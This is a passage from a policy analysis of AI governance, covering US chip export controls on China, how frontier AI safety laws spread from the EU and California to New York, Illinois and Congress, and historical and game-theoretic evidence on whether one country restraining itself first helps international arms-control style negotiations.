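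Supporters say that chip controls slow China down and give the United States something to bargain with. Anthropic reports that Chinese AI executives describe the shortage of computing power as a main constraint. One called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge". Developers also need computing power for the experiments that lead to better methods, so a shortage may set China back more over time. If this is right, the controls could lengthen the American lead, which might let the United States slow its own AI development without falling behind.

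Critics answer that controls make a rival more hostile and more determined to do without American technology. When the United States restricted chip-making tools and blacklisted another 140 companies and organisations in December 2024, China retaliated by announcing a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, as Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China’s Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) reports. The controls also give Chinese chip makers customers who might otherwise buy from Nvidia.

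China was already seeking independence in chips when Washington began to tighten its controls on advanced chips in 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* traces that goal to a 2014 national plan to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030. This is good evidence that China would have pursued self-sufficiency without the controls, but it doesn't settle whether they made China pursue it faster.

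Both sides could be right over different periods. Controls might deprive Chinese developers of chips now and leave China with a stronger chip industry in ten years. The early shortage matters more if dangerous AI arrives by 2028, but if it arrives in the late 2040s, the United States may have used up its main source of influence long before needing it.

The claim about leverage also depends on what Washington does with the controls. A government can bargain with a restriction only if it is willing to lift it in return for something. With the H200 licences, Washington relaxed the controls without asking Chinese developers for any limit on AI. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which members of Congress want to attach to the annual defence bill, would instead permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. The ban might provide more time, but it would be harder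 to trade for a safety agreement.

The November rule is a chance to test whether controls buy time. If they do, Chinese developers should have less rented computing power after February 2027, their largest training runs should grow more slowly than American ones, and the measured gap between the two countries' models should widen some months later. If developers lose the computing power but the gap stays the same, the controls matter less than their supporters think. If developers keep the computing power, the test would show only that enforcement failed.

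Testing whether controls speed up self-sufficiency takes longer. China's 2014 plan covered the whole chip industry, while American controls focus on its most advanced parts. If investment and output grew faster in the restricted parts of the industry than in the rest after each new control, that would suggest the controls sped up that growth. Another test is what Chinese companies do when they can freely buy American chips. If they stop buying Huawei's chips, the controls were protecting Huawei. If Beijing makes them buy Chinese chips anyway, lifting the controls would do little to slow China's push for self-sufficiency.

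## Do other governments copy the first rules?

A rule that covers only one country's developers would achieve much more if other governments copied it. Governor Newsom seems to have hoped for this. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it. Within ten months, New York and Illinois had passed laws based on it, and members of Congress had introduced a federal bill that shared much of its wording. But all of this copying happened within the United States, and the copied rules were sometimes weaker.

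### Two ways a rule can spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to shape products and laws outside Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the idea to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguish a de facto effect, in which companies follow an EU rule in other markets too, from a de jure effect, in which other governments pass similar laws.

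The de facto effect depends on what is cheapest for a company. As an invented example, suppose a European safety rule costs an AI company $20 million to meet, and the company earns $1 billion a year in Europe. The company will want to stay, and it could maintain a separate European version of its model for another $50 million. If following the rule everywhere instead costs only $10 million more in delays and lost features, it will do that. But if the rule forbids something that earns $500 million a year outside Europe, it will pay for the separate version. Companies are therefore more likely to spread a cheap rule than a strict one.

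Siegmann and Anderljung expect the effect to be strongest where the market is large, customers can't easily buy elsewhere, the regulator can enforce its rules, and separate versions are expensive. The cost of separate versions depends partly on how early a rule affects development. A company may need two models if a rule makes it change its training data, but it can add a required warning label at the end.

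Disclosure duties meet these conditions well. Anyone can read a safety framework that a company posts for Californians, and a company that sells one model worldwide needs to test that model only once. Limits on capability meet the conditions less well, because a company could obey a European limit by selling Europeans a weaker model and using the stronger one at home. Meta split its products in a similar way in 2024, when it kept Llama models that process images out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

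Siegmann and Anderljung give several reasons why governments might copy a law. Legislators may want a ready-made template, the EU can promote its approach through international bodies or trade conditions, and companies that already comply may lobby for their domestic competitors to face the same duties. They tentatively concluded that parts of the EU's AI Act were likely both to change what companies do outside the EU and to be copied by other governments. But they were writing before the Act covered general-purpose models, so their forecast was not about frontier rules.

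### From Brussels to Congress

Readers can trace individual clauses from one text to the next across the EU's Code of Practice, the three American state laws and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act. Each interval in the table is the time since the previous text.

| Text | Threshold for the main duties | Safety framework | Incident deadline | Outside checks | Evidence of borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
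| EU Code of Practice, published 10 July 2025 | 10^25 operations, or designation by the regulator | Yes, for companies that sign | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | Negotiators on the AI Act used a 2023 American order as a benchmark |
| SB 53, signed 29 September 2025 (under 3 months) | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Yes, published | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | None required | Only a resemblance to the EU code |
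| RAISE Act as amended, signed 27 March 2026 (6 months) | Same as SB 53 | Yes, published and "in detail" | 72 hours, or 24 as in SB 53 | None required | Documented, from SB 53 |
| SB 315, signed 6 July 2026 (over 3 months) | Same as SB 53 | Yes, published from 2028 | Same as RAISE | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Documented, from SB 53 and RAISE |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced 23 July 2026 (17 days) | Over 10^26 operations, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Yes, published and subject to federal minimum requirements | Same as RAISE | Yearly compliance audit, plus licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Nearly identical passages, but no direct proof |

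The first step probably isn't a Brussels effect, though it looks like one. In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature credits California's own expert group and doesn't mention the EU. CSIS traces the shared ideas further back, to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which set the threshold of 10^26 operations that the American states later used.

CSIS calls what followed "coevolution". The same companies, researchers and campaigners advised legislators on both sides of the Atlantic. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, co-wrote the Californian experts' report and was vice chair of the group that drafted the EU code's transparency chapter. Much of the rules' content also came from the companies. SB 53's findings note that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so legislators were partly copying existing company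 practice.

New York also influenced California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53 mirrored the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had already passed. That version was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature when California enacted its law.

The negotiations over New York's RAISE Act are the clearest case of copying in the chain. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul opened with a proposal that copied California's SB 53 "nearly verbatim". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless she could replace its whole text with California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general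 business law* (2026) even kept California's finding that AI could help with "wildfire forecasting and prevention".

This copying made New York's bill weaker. The legislature's version would have stopped companies from releasing unsafe models, but the final one does not. City & State New York points out that the original test for coverage, based on computing costs, could also have covered Chinese companies, which generally have lower revenues, though New York would still have struggled to enforce it against them. The bill's sponsors did get California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents cut to 72 hours, a requirement that companies report when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, and a new state office to oversee AI.

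Legislators can also borrow ideas that failed earlier. The 72-hour deadline had already appeared in California's failed SB 1047. According to CSIS, New York's legislators dropped a duty to use outside evaluators from the RAISE Act, and California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Illinois then kept an audit duty in a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as modelled "in significant part" on those two laws.

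The federal bill has a similar audit duty, often in the same words. Both the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) require auditors with "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models" and summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The Illinois amendment dates from 19 May, two months before the federal text, so Congress may well have copied it, but both could have used a third draft.

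The FRONTIER Act would also fix some weaknesses in the state laws. A company would have to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control, even if nobody got hurt. The Act's spending test would cover some developers with large budgets and little revenue. State audits check whether a company follows its own framework, but federally licensed verifiers would also judge whether the largest companies' precautions were adequate. But the official in charge could only raise the compute threshold, not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power.

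None of this is law yet. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act has the most in common with the Western laws. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, nine months before Newsom signed SB 53, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The government's decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, as Biden's order did.

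Other parts of the Korean act look more European, such as special duties for "high-impact" AI in fields like health care and hiring, and a requirement that large foreign companies appoint a local representative. Korean legislators could have drawn on both models, but they were already debating AI bills before the EU finished its act, and similar clauses alone don't prove borrowing. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised companies at least a year before it would impose any.

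Japan did not follow the EU. Its AI Promotion Act of May 2025 has no compute threshold and no fines. The government can investigate harmful uses and advise companies, which are expected to cooperate. The EU had approved much stricter rules a year earlier, so Japan evidently did not find the EU's example persuasive. Japan had, however, led the G7 talks that produced a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI in 2023. The code recommends risk assessments and incident reports, among other measures, but Japan did not make these binding at home.

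China's Interim Measures can't have been copied from the Western frontier laws because they took effect about a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force and more than two years before SB 53. The Measures' algorithm filing requirement comes from China's own earlier rules for recommendation algorithms, and they are meant largely to control what chatbots tell the Chinese public.

Chinese officials have since taken up some of the same concerns as Western governments. A government-backed framework from September 2025 discusses AI that escapes human control and AI that helps people build weapons, but it is guidance and creates no duties like those in SB 53. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and MiniMax, also signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that CSIS counts among the forerunners of the current laws. These promises don't seem to have changed much across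 the industry. By Anthropic's count, few leading Chinese laboratories had published safety test results as of 2025.

### When governments retreat

Some governments have weakened or delayed their own rules before others had much chance to copy them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Some will now start in December 2027, 16 months late, and the rest in August 2028, a year late. Siegmann and Anderljung expected these requirements to have the strongest de facto effect, so nobody can properly test their forecast yet.

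Colorado looked like an early American follower of the EU when it passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024. The law resembled the EU's approach and focused on discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators first postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it with a narrower law within about two years of its passage.

Both retreats are weaker evidence about frontier rules than they may seem, because duties for high-risk uses affect thousands of ordinary businesses, while SB 53 and its successors affect a handful of very large developers that already do much of what these laws require. The EU's duties for general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026 as planned. But a frontier rule strict enough to stop a dangerous project would also be expensive, and the affected companies would have the money and the motive to fight it.

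The federal government has tried to stop states from copying one another. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, then dropped it. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that agencies limit AI funding to states with burdensome rules, and that the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state laws interfered with its work. California, New York and Illinois passed AI laws anyway, but the pressure may have deterred other states.

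The FRONTIER Act would spread the state rules and end the process that produced them. States could no longer impose new duties on developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws much more broadly, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Even the narrower version would stop another state from doing what Illinois did when it adopted an audit duty that two larger states had rejected. This would matter less if Congress updated the federal law regularly.

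### Would a rival copy a limit?

Legislators have most readily copied duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and outside audits may be starting to spread. None of the five texts in the table caps the capability of the models companies may build or the compute they may use to train them. The FRONTIER Act's proposed emergency power comes closest, but it would apply only to a model that posed an imminent danger. CSIS describes the measures that have spread as the minimum that everyone involved could accept.

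Rivals sometimes copy each other's laws. China's Personal Information Protection Law borrows heavily from the EU's data protection regulation, including its application to foreign companies and its fines based on turnover. The law also served Beijing's effort to gain more control over China's technology companies. Beijing might copy a reporting duty for similar reasons, since officials would learn from the reports what Chinese developers were doing.

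But China's law took effect 41 months after the European one began to apply. If China copied SB 53 after the same interval, its version would take effect in mid-2029, more than a year after the date by which Amodei expects powerful AI. A limit would probably take longer, because China would have to give up capability while its rival might still be building. No major power has yet imposed such a limit on its own companies, so there is no direct evidence of how China would respond to one.

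## Does acting first help or hurt negotiations with a rival?

A rival that would not copy a limit on its own might still accept one in a treaty. Many supporters of national AI rules hope that acting first would make such a treaty easier to reach by proving that the home country is serious, but its negotiators could no longer offer the limit as a concession.

### How domestic law shapes a bargain

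Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one level and with domestic legislators, agencies and interest groups at the other, and a deal needs acceptance at both. This applies in undemocratic countries too, because generals or party factions can block a deal without a vote. Putnam mentions Japan in 1930, where the military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty.

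Putnam calls the set of deals that a country would ratify its win-set, and two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap. Suppose they are negotiating how many months developers must test a new AI model before using it. The home country would ratify any period of at least two months, and its rival any period of up to five, so they could settle anywhere in between. If the home country passes a law with a four-month minimum, and its legislature refuses to go lower, the deal has to fall between four and five months, which is closer to what the home country wanted. But if the law sets a minimum of six months, no deal is possible, because the rival would ratify five at most.

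The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Putnam quotes, recognized that a government's own law can help or hurt it in negotiations. The law gives the government a firm position that its partners can see, but it creates a risk of stalemate if they can't concede that much.

A law can also make a promise more believable. Countries sometimes break agreements because they gain from cheating, but Putnam stresses that a sincere leader may also fail to win domestic approval for a promise. In the 1960s, American trade negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused.

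Beijing has good reason to worry about this kind of failure. A president who promised to cap American training runs would probably need a law to enforce the cap. A formal treaty would need two thirds of the Senate, and no court can enforce the White House accord with the AI companies. The promise would be much more convincing if Congress had already given a regulator the power to stop a training run and the regulator had used it. The state transparency laws don't give regulators that power, so they do little to show that Washington could keep such a promise.

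However, a domestic law can make a government less flexible. Suppose 45 percent of legislators want deal A and would rather have no deal than deal B, another 45 percent want the reverse, and the remaining 10 percent would accept either. Either deal could pass with 55 percent. If 90 percent accepted only A, a negotiator could no longer offer B. Legislators who had spent years agreeing on a national AI law might become similarly attached to it. Putnam cites Henry Kissinger's observation that governments are reluctant to risk "a hard-won domestic consensus" in international talks.

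Sometimes an international deal makes a domestic policy possible. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, and the United States agreed to lift price controls on domestic oil. Each policy had supporters at home who had been losing the argument until foreign governments offered something in return. President Carter kept his promise even though Germany and Japan had carried out theirs more than six months earlier.

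Legislators who would never slow American AI companies unilaterally might accept limits on them if China agreed to equal limits. Passing limits at home before negotiating could therefore be harder than passing them as part of an agreement with China.

### What a costly restriction can reveal

A government that plans to cheat can make the same promises as one that doesn't. A burdensome restriction can help a rival tell them apart if it burdens the cheater more.

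Suppose any government gains 4 points by being trusted. An honest government already intends to slow AI development, so it loses only 2 points by starting six months early, while a government that secretly wants to win the race would lose 6. Only the honest government has a reason to start early, so a rival can learn something from the decision. A rival would learn nothing from a restriction that made either government lose only 1 point, because both would accept it.

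Current transparency rules resemble the 1-point restriction. Scott Alexander roughly estimates that the evaluations they require add about 0.1% to the cost of a next-generation model. A government determined to win the race could easily afford that.

A first move can also reveal how hard the problem is. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, models countries that share a pollution problem and don't know how much it would cost to cut their emissions. The signal works as follows:

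1. The cost is similar in every country, but at first nobody knows whether it is high or low.
2. One country pays to find out and learns that it is low.
3. An announcement would not convince the others, because they can't check it and know that the country would benefit if they cut more.
4. The country therefore cuts its own emissions by more than would make sense if the cost were high.
5. The others conclude that cuts would be cheap for them as well, and make more of them.

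If American companies tested every new model for three months and still made good profits, Chinese officials might decide that testing was cheaper than they had feared. But they would have to believe that the costs were similar in China, whose companies have fewer chips and are trying to catch up. Brandt finds that a first move is less likely to be worthwhile when the two sides' costs are less closely related, or when the first mover's information is imperfect.

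Brandt also suspects that first movers tend to be too optimistic. The country most willing to go first is the one that expects the strongest response from others, so it has probably overestimated that response. This resembles the winner's curse at an auction, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overvalued the item.

### When restraint weakens a bargaining position

Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, reached a more discouraging result. In this model, each country *i* chooses how much to cut its emissions, *xᵢ*. It benefits from the total cut by all countries, *X*, but pays only for its own. It therefore keeps cutting until

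*Bᵢ*′(*X*) = *Cᵢ*′(*xᵢ*),

where the left side is its own benefit from one more unit and the right side is the cost of that unit. Further cuts bring less benefit as the total grows, and each country's costs rise as it cuts more. Hoel then supposes that one country acts as if every unit brought it an extra benefit *h*, perhaps because its citizens care about the rest of the world.

Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, put numbers on the model for a laboratory experiment with five countries. When country 1 has no extra motive to cut emissions, it cuts 30 units and the other four cut 47 each, for a total of 218. When it gets satisfaction from doing more, it cuts 40. Another unit is then worth less to the others, so each of them cuts only 46, and the total rises by six units to 224. Country 1's payoff, not counting that satisfaction, falls by about 9 percent, while each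 of the others gains about 5 percent.

Before any negotiation, the world is better off, though by less than the first mover might have hoped. Hoel's warning applies if the countries then negotiate.

A simpler example, again with invented numbers, shows why. Two countries can each test new AI models for up to six extra months. For each extra month, the country doing the testing loses 2 points, after counting any safety it gains itself, and the other country gains 3. Without a deal, neither does any extra testing. If both agree to six months, each gets 18 − 12 = 6 points, so both would sign.

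Now suppose that the home country passes a law requiring three months of testing, whatever its rival does:

| | No first move | Home country commits to three months |
|---|---|---|
| Home country's points if talks fail | 0 | −6 |
| Rival's points if talks fail | 0 | 9 |
| Rival's points from a deal of six months each | 6 | 6 |
| Most months the rival would accept in return for six | 6 | 4.5 |

The rival now gets 9 points without signing anything, so it would reject the equal deal it would have accepted before. It would agree to at most four and a half months of testing. A standard bargaining rule, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, would require only three and a quarter months from it. Total testing would then fall from 12 months to 9.25. If the countries had never negotiated, the same law would have raised the total from zero to three months.

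In Hoel's model, too, cuts made in advance can leave total emissions higher after negotiations than if nobody had moved first. Konrad and Thum (2014), in *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information*, find that when countries don't know one another's costs, a unilateral commitment makes an efficient agreement less likely because it leaves less to gain from agreeing. In the testing example, the two countries' joint gain from agreeing to six months each falls from 12 points to 9.

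The bargaining result depends heavily on the law staying in force if the talks fail. If the law expired unless the rival accepted a similar rule, the rival could not count on those 9 points, and the equal deal would remain possible. A government that wants to act first without weakening its position could therefore make its restriction temporary or conditional. But a conditional law would do less to reduce the danger if the rival refused.

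Hoel also assumes that the other countries are selfish and learn nothing from the first move. He explicitly leaves aside whether they might follow a good example. These assumptions exclude the kinds of signals Brandt describes, so the two models are compatible.

Hoel's model also assumes that one country's restraint makes restraint less valuable to the others. For AI catastrophes, the opposite may be true. In the earlier example with four home developers and two foreign ones, halving each foreign developer's risk from 10 to 5 percent lowers the total risk by about 7.5 percentage points. If the home developers posed no risk, the same foreign precautions would lower it by about 9.3 points. A rival that cares about surviving therefore has more reason to be careful when the home country is careful, though one that cares mainly about winning may still see a chance to overtake.

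Sturm and Weimann also tested whether setting an example influences real people. They had 120 economics students play ten rounds in groups of five. In half of the groups, country 1 chose its cut first and the others saw its choice. In the early rounds, most leaders chose a cut close to the best level for the group, about 80 units, while a selfish leader would have chosen between 18 and 25. But few followers made similar cuts, and most exploited the leader and the followers who did cooperate.

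The researchers had taught the students the selfish solution beforehand, and the players could not negotiate or offer anything in return. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that setting a good example is often not enough by itself, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a government sets an example and then bargains. An earlier experiment by Van der Heijden and Moxnes found that leaders did influence followers, though not enough to make leading profitable.

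### Five first moves

Past cases in which a government acted first provide some evidence. The table shows how many years after each first move a related treaty was signed and entered into force.

| First move | Related treaty | Years to signature | Years to entry into force | Did the main rivals follow before the treaty? | Could others see cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States renounces biological weapons, November 1969 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 2.4 | 5.3 | No | Hardly |
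| Soviet Union suspends nuclear tests, March 1958 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 5.3 | 5.5 | Yes, after seven months, but only until 1961 | Yes above ground, less reliably below |
| United States bans most CFC aerosols, March 1978 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 9.5 | 10.8 | Partly | Fairly well |
| United States bans foreign bribery, December 1977 | OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, 1997 | 20.0 | 21.2 | No | Poorly |
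| Soviet Union suspends nuclear tests again, August 1985 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 11.1 | Not in force | No | Mostly |

These intervals include years when nobody was seriously negotiating. The last pair is only loosely connected, because the 1996 treaty came after the Cold War had ended and the Soviet Union had dissolved.

### Biological weapons and the Soviet breach

The Biological Weapons Convention was the fastest of these treaties to be concluded, but it also suffered the worst breach. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon ended the American programme for offensive biological weapons without asking for anything in return, and promised to destroy the stocks. The encyclopedia entry *Biological Weapons Convention* gives the programme's budget as $300 million a year. But the United States gave up less than that figure suggests, because a six-month government review had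 concluded that the weapons gave it no compelling military advantage.

Nixon had other motives. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that he wanted to persuade other countries that biological weapons weren't worth having, although secret American trials had shown they could kill on a large scale. He was also under heavy criticism for the use of herbicides in Vietnam.

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, a year before Nixon renounced them. The Soviet Union at first wanted to deal with chemical and biological weapons together. It accepted a separate treaty in March 1971 and signed the convention in April 1972. The American renunciation probably helped, but negotiators already had the British proposal.

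The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of laboratories with a civilian cover. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. The programme continued until at least that year.

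The Biological Weapons Convention provides for no routine inspections. A country could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. If he is right, Nixon's unilateral renunciation of biological weapons failed to convince some of the people who mattered most that the United States had stopped making them, because outsiders can hardly tell a laboratory that has stopped making weapons from one that is hiding them.

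The American move may not have caused the Soviet breach, because the Soviet programme dated from the 1920s and Soviet leaders might have expanded it anyway. But the case shows that a rival can sign a treaty soon after the other side acts first and still do the opposite of what it promised. Governments might face a similar problem with an agreement on AI if a secret training run looked like ordinary work in a data centre.

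### Two suspensions of nuclear tests

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. The timing suited Moscow, which had just finished a large series of tests while the United States and Britain were about to begin theirs. The Western countries tested through the summer, and the Soviet Union resumed in the autumn.

In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests once talks opened on 31 October. After two more Soviet tests in early November, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union reciprocated one another's restraint and stopped testing for nearly three years, although no treaty required it.

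The Soviet Union abruptly ended the pause in nuclear testing on 1 September 1961 with a series that included the largest bomb ever exploded, and the United States resumed testing two weeks later. The two sides reached a treaty only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened their leaders, and while the public was alarmed about radioactive fallout.

On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Unlike Nixon's renunciation, this promise was conditional, so the Soviet Union would have lost the benefit by testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water 56 days later. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on the inspections needed to distinguish some of them from earthquakes. France and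 China refused to join, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev tried another suspension of nuclear tests in 1985. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban*, it took effect on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and covered the underground tests that the 1963 treaty still allowed. Gorbachev first planned it to last until the end of the year, then extended it through March 1986 and promised to continue until the next American test, which came on 10 April. The official Soviet news agency announced the end of the suspension, but Gorbachev extended it again after the Chernobyl accident.

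The United States never joined the Soviet suspension of nuclear testing. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won’t Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn’t* quotes President Reagan's spokesman as saying that nuclear weapons remained an important part of American deterrence. Officials in Washington also had reason to remember that the Soviet Union had suddenly resumed testing in 1961. According to Moscow's count, reported in the Los Angeles Times (1986), the United States carried out 24 tests during the suspension, including four it did not announce.

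Opposition grew inside the Soviet Union. A Reagan Library document describes a televised speech in which Gorbachev answered letters from citizens who feared that the suspension was risky. In December 1986, the Los Angeles Times (1986) cited diplomats who said that the military was pressing him to end the suspension because it claimed to be falling behind. This pressure belongs to the domestic table in Putnam's model, which applied here even in a one-party state.

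Soviet officials also considered publicity. In an internal proposal of 8 December 1986, now held by the Wilson Center (1986), they recommended resuming nuclear tests only after the first American test of 1987, to preserve the "positive foreign policy result" of the suspension. The United States tested in early February, and the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Will End Ban on Nuclear Tests* (1987) reports a Soviet minister saying that security concerns had dictated the decision to resume. The Soviet Union tested again on 26 February, after almost 19 months without a test.

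The Reagan administration wanted to keep testing, which seems to have been a bigger obstacle than cheating. If Moscow's figure for unannounced American tests was correct, the Soviets could detect at least some explosions that Washington had kept quiet. In 1986 Gorbachev let American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. A first mover can prove its sincerity convincingly and still get nothing if its rival values its own freedom to act more than a deal.

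Five years later, though, in September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Gorbachev also suspended Soviet nuclear tests again, and Congress suspended American tests in 1992.

UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, compares the initiatives of 1969, 1985 and 1991. It concludes that countries can make such moves quickly and flexibly, and that doing so may restart stalled negotiations. That flexibility also made the moves easy to reverse, as the Soviet test suspensions of 1958 and 1985 showed. The different results in 1985 and 1991 probably had more to do with the end of the Cold War than with the design of the offers.

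### Spray cans and bribes

Putnam points out that people who lose little when talks fail are harder to persuade to accept a deal. A one-sided rule can make the companies it covers easier to persuade, because they already bear the cost of complying and so have a reason to want the same rule for their competitors. Hoel's model leaves out lobbying by such companies because it treats each country as a single decision-maker.

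In March 1978, the United States banned non-essential aerosol sprays that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which scientists suspected of destroying the ozone layer. Aerosols had accounted for about half of American CFC use, but companies could switch to other propellants cheaply. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The European Community, a major producer, agreed only to cut its aerosol use by 30 percent and cap its production capacity.

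These national rules made negotiations harder. The United States and its partners proposed a worldwide ban on CFC aerosols, while the Europeans proposed a worldwide cap on production capacity. Each side wanted the policy it had already adopted, and in March 1985 they signed a framework convention that set no limits.

Two months later, British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica. American producers had begun to expect stricter rules at home, and in 1986 the largest of them, DuPont, endorsed international limits. It probably wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits, and could hope to sell substitutes. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs in stages.

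The Montreal Protocol also shows how acting early can be a disadvantage. It measured cuts in CFCs from 1986 levels, so the United States got no credit for giving up CFC aerosols in 1978. European companies could still make cheap cuts in spray cans, while American ones had to start with more difficult uses such as refrigeration and cleaning electronics.

Cheating was fairly easy to detect because only a few companies made CFCs and governments had to report production. Scientists can also measure the gases in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC had risen again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

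American companies waited much longer for their foreign competitors to face the same ban on bribery. In December 1977, after more than 400 American companies had admitted to questionable payments, Congress made it a crime to bribe foreign officials. Exporters complained that they lost contracts to competitors who could still pay bribes. Germany and several other countries let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes well into the 1990s.

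In 1988 Congress asked the president to seek an agreement on foreign bribery within the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Its members signed a convention in December 1997, almost exactly 20 years after the United States passed its own law. Lobbying by American business helped, but so did corruption scandals in Europe and the end of the Cold War, which left Western governments with less reason to tolerate corrupt allies. Because bribery is secret, members rely largely on reviewing one another's laws and prosecutions, and enforcement has been uneven.

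The American commitment also proved reversible. In February 2025, President Trump ordered a pause in new foreign bribery investigations, though Congress had not changed the law. The Justice Department resumed them in June with narrower priorities. A foreign government deciding whether to trust an American AI limit would have to consider that a later president might stop enforcing it.

### What the cases can show about AI

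Four of the five first moves were followed within about 20 years by a treaty that had broad support and took effect. That record probably overstates how often acting first works, because people tend to forget restrictions that nobody else adopted. They remember the aerosol ban partly because the Montreal Protocol followed it. If 15 other comparable moves had failed and been forgotten, the success rate would be 20 percent instead of 80.

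We can't be sure that acting first caused the successes either, since the ozone hole, the missile crisis and the British proposal on biological weapons might have led to treaties anyway. Hoel claims only that restraint in advance can make an agreement weaker, not that it rules one out. We can't test that claim because nobody knows what the United States could have obtained in 1987 if it had kept its aerosols as a bargaining chip.

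The cases are better evidence against sweeping claims than for them. They show that one country's restraint does not always ruin later negotiations or lead its rival to follow, and that countries do not always comply with agreements they sign.

None of these earlier cases of acting first involved a race to build a commercially valuable technology. The bans on CFCs and bribes cost businesses money, but no company expected a lead of a few months to decide who would dominate the world economy. The first movers also tended to give up things they valued little, such as weapons with doubtful military uses or further testing when they had just completed a round of tests. The Soviet test suspension that began in 1985 became a greater sacrifice the longer it lasted, so the military fought it. A pause in frontier AI would be a much greater sacrifice than most of these, so it would send a stronger signal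 but be harder to keep up.

Short timelines also leave about five years at most to reach an agreement. Of the five treaties, only the Biological Weapons Convention was signed within five years of the first move, and none entered into force that quickly. Still, Kennedy's promise led to a signed treaty in eight weeks because both governments already wanted one and had spent years on the technical questions.

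These findings suggest that reporting duties and binding limits would affect the AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 in different ways. A reporting duty leaves American companies free to build, so it gives away little that Beijing would bargain for and sends only a weak signal. A binding limit could send a strong signal, but Washington would keep more to bargain with if it followed Kennedy's example and made the limit depend on what China does. A conditional limit would work only if each side could see whether the other was complying.

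## What would international limits add, and could they arrive in time?

National law gives neither American nor Chinese inspectors the right to enter data centres in the other country, so the two governments could pass equally strict AI laws and still suspect each other of ignoring them. An international agreement could let each side check the other's compliance and make each side's restraint depend on the results.

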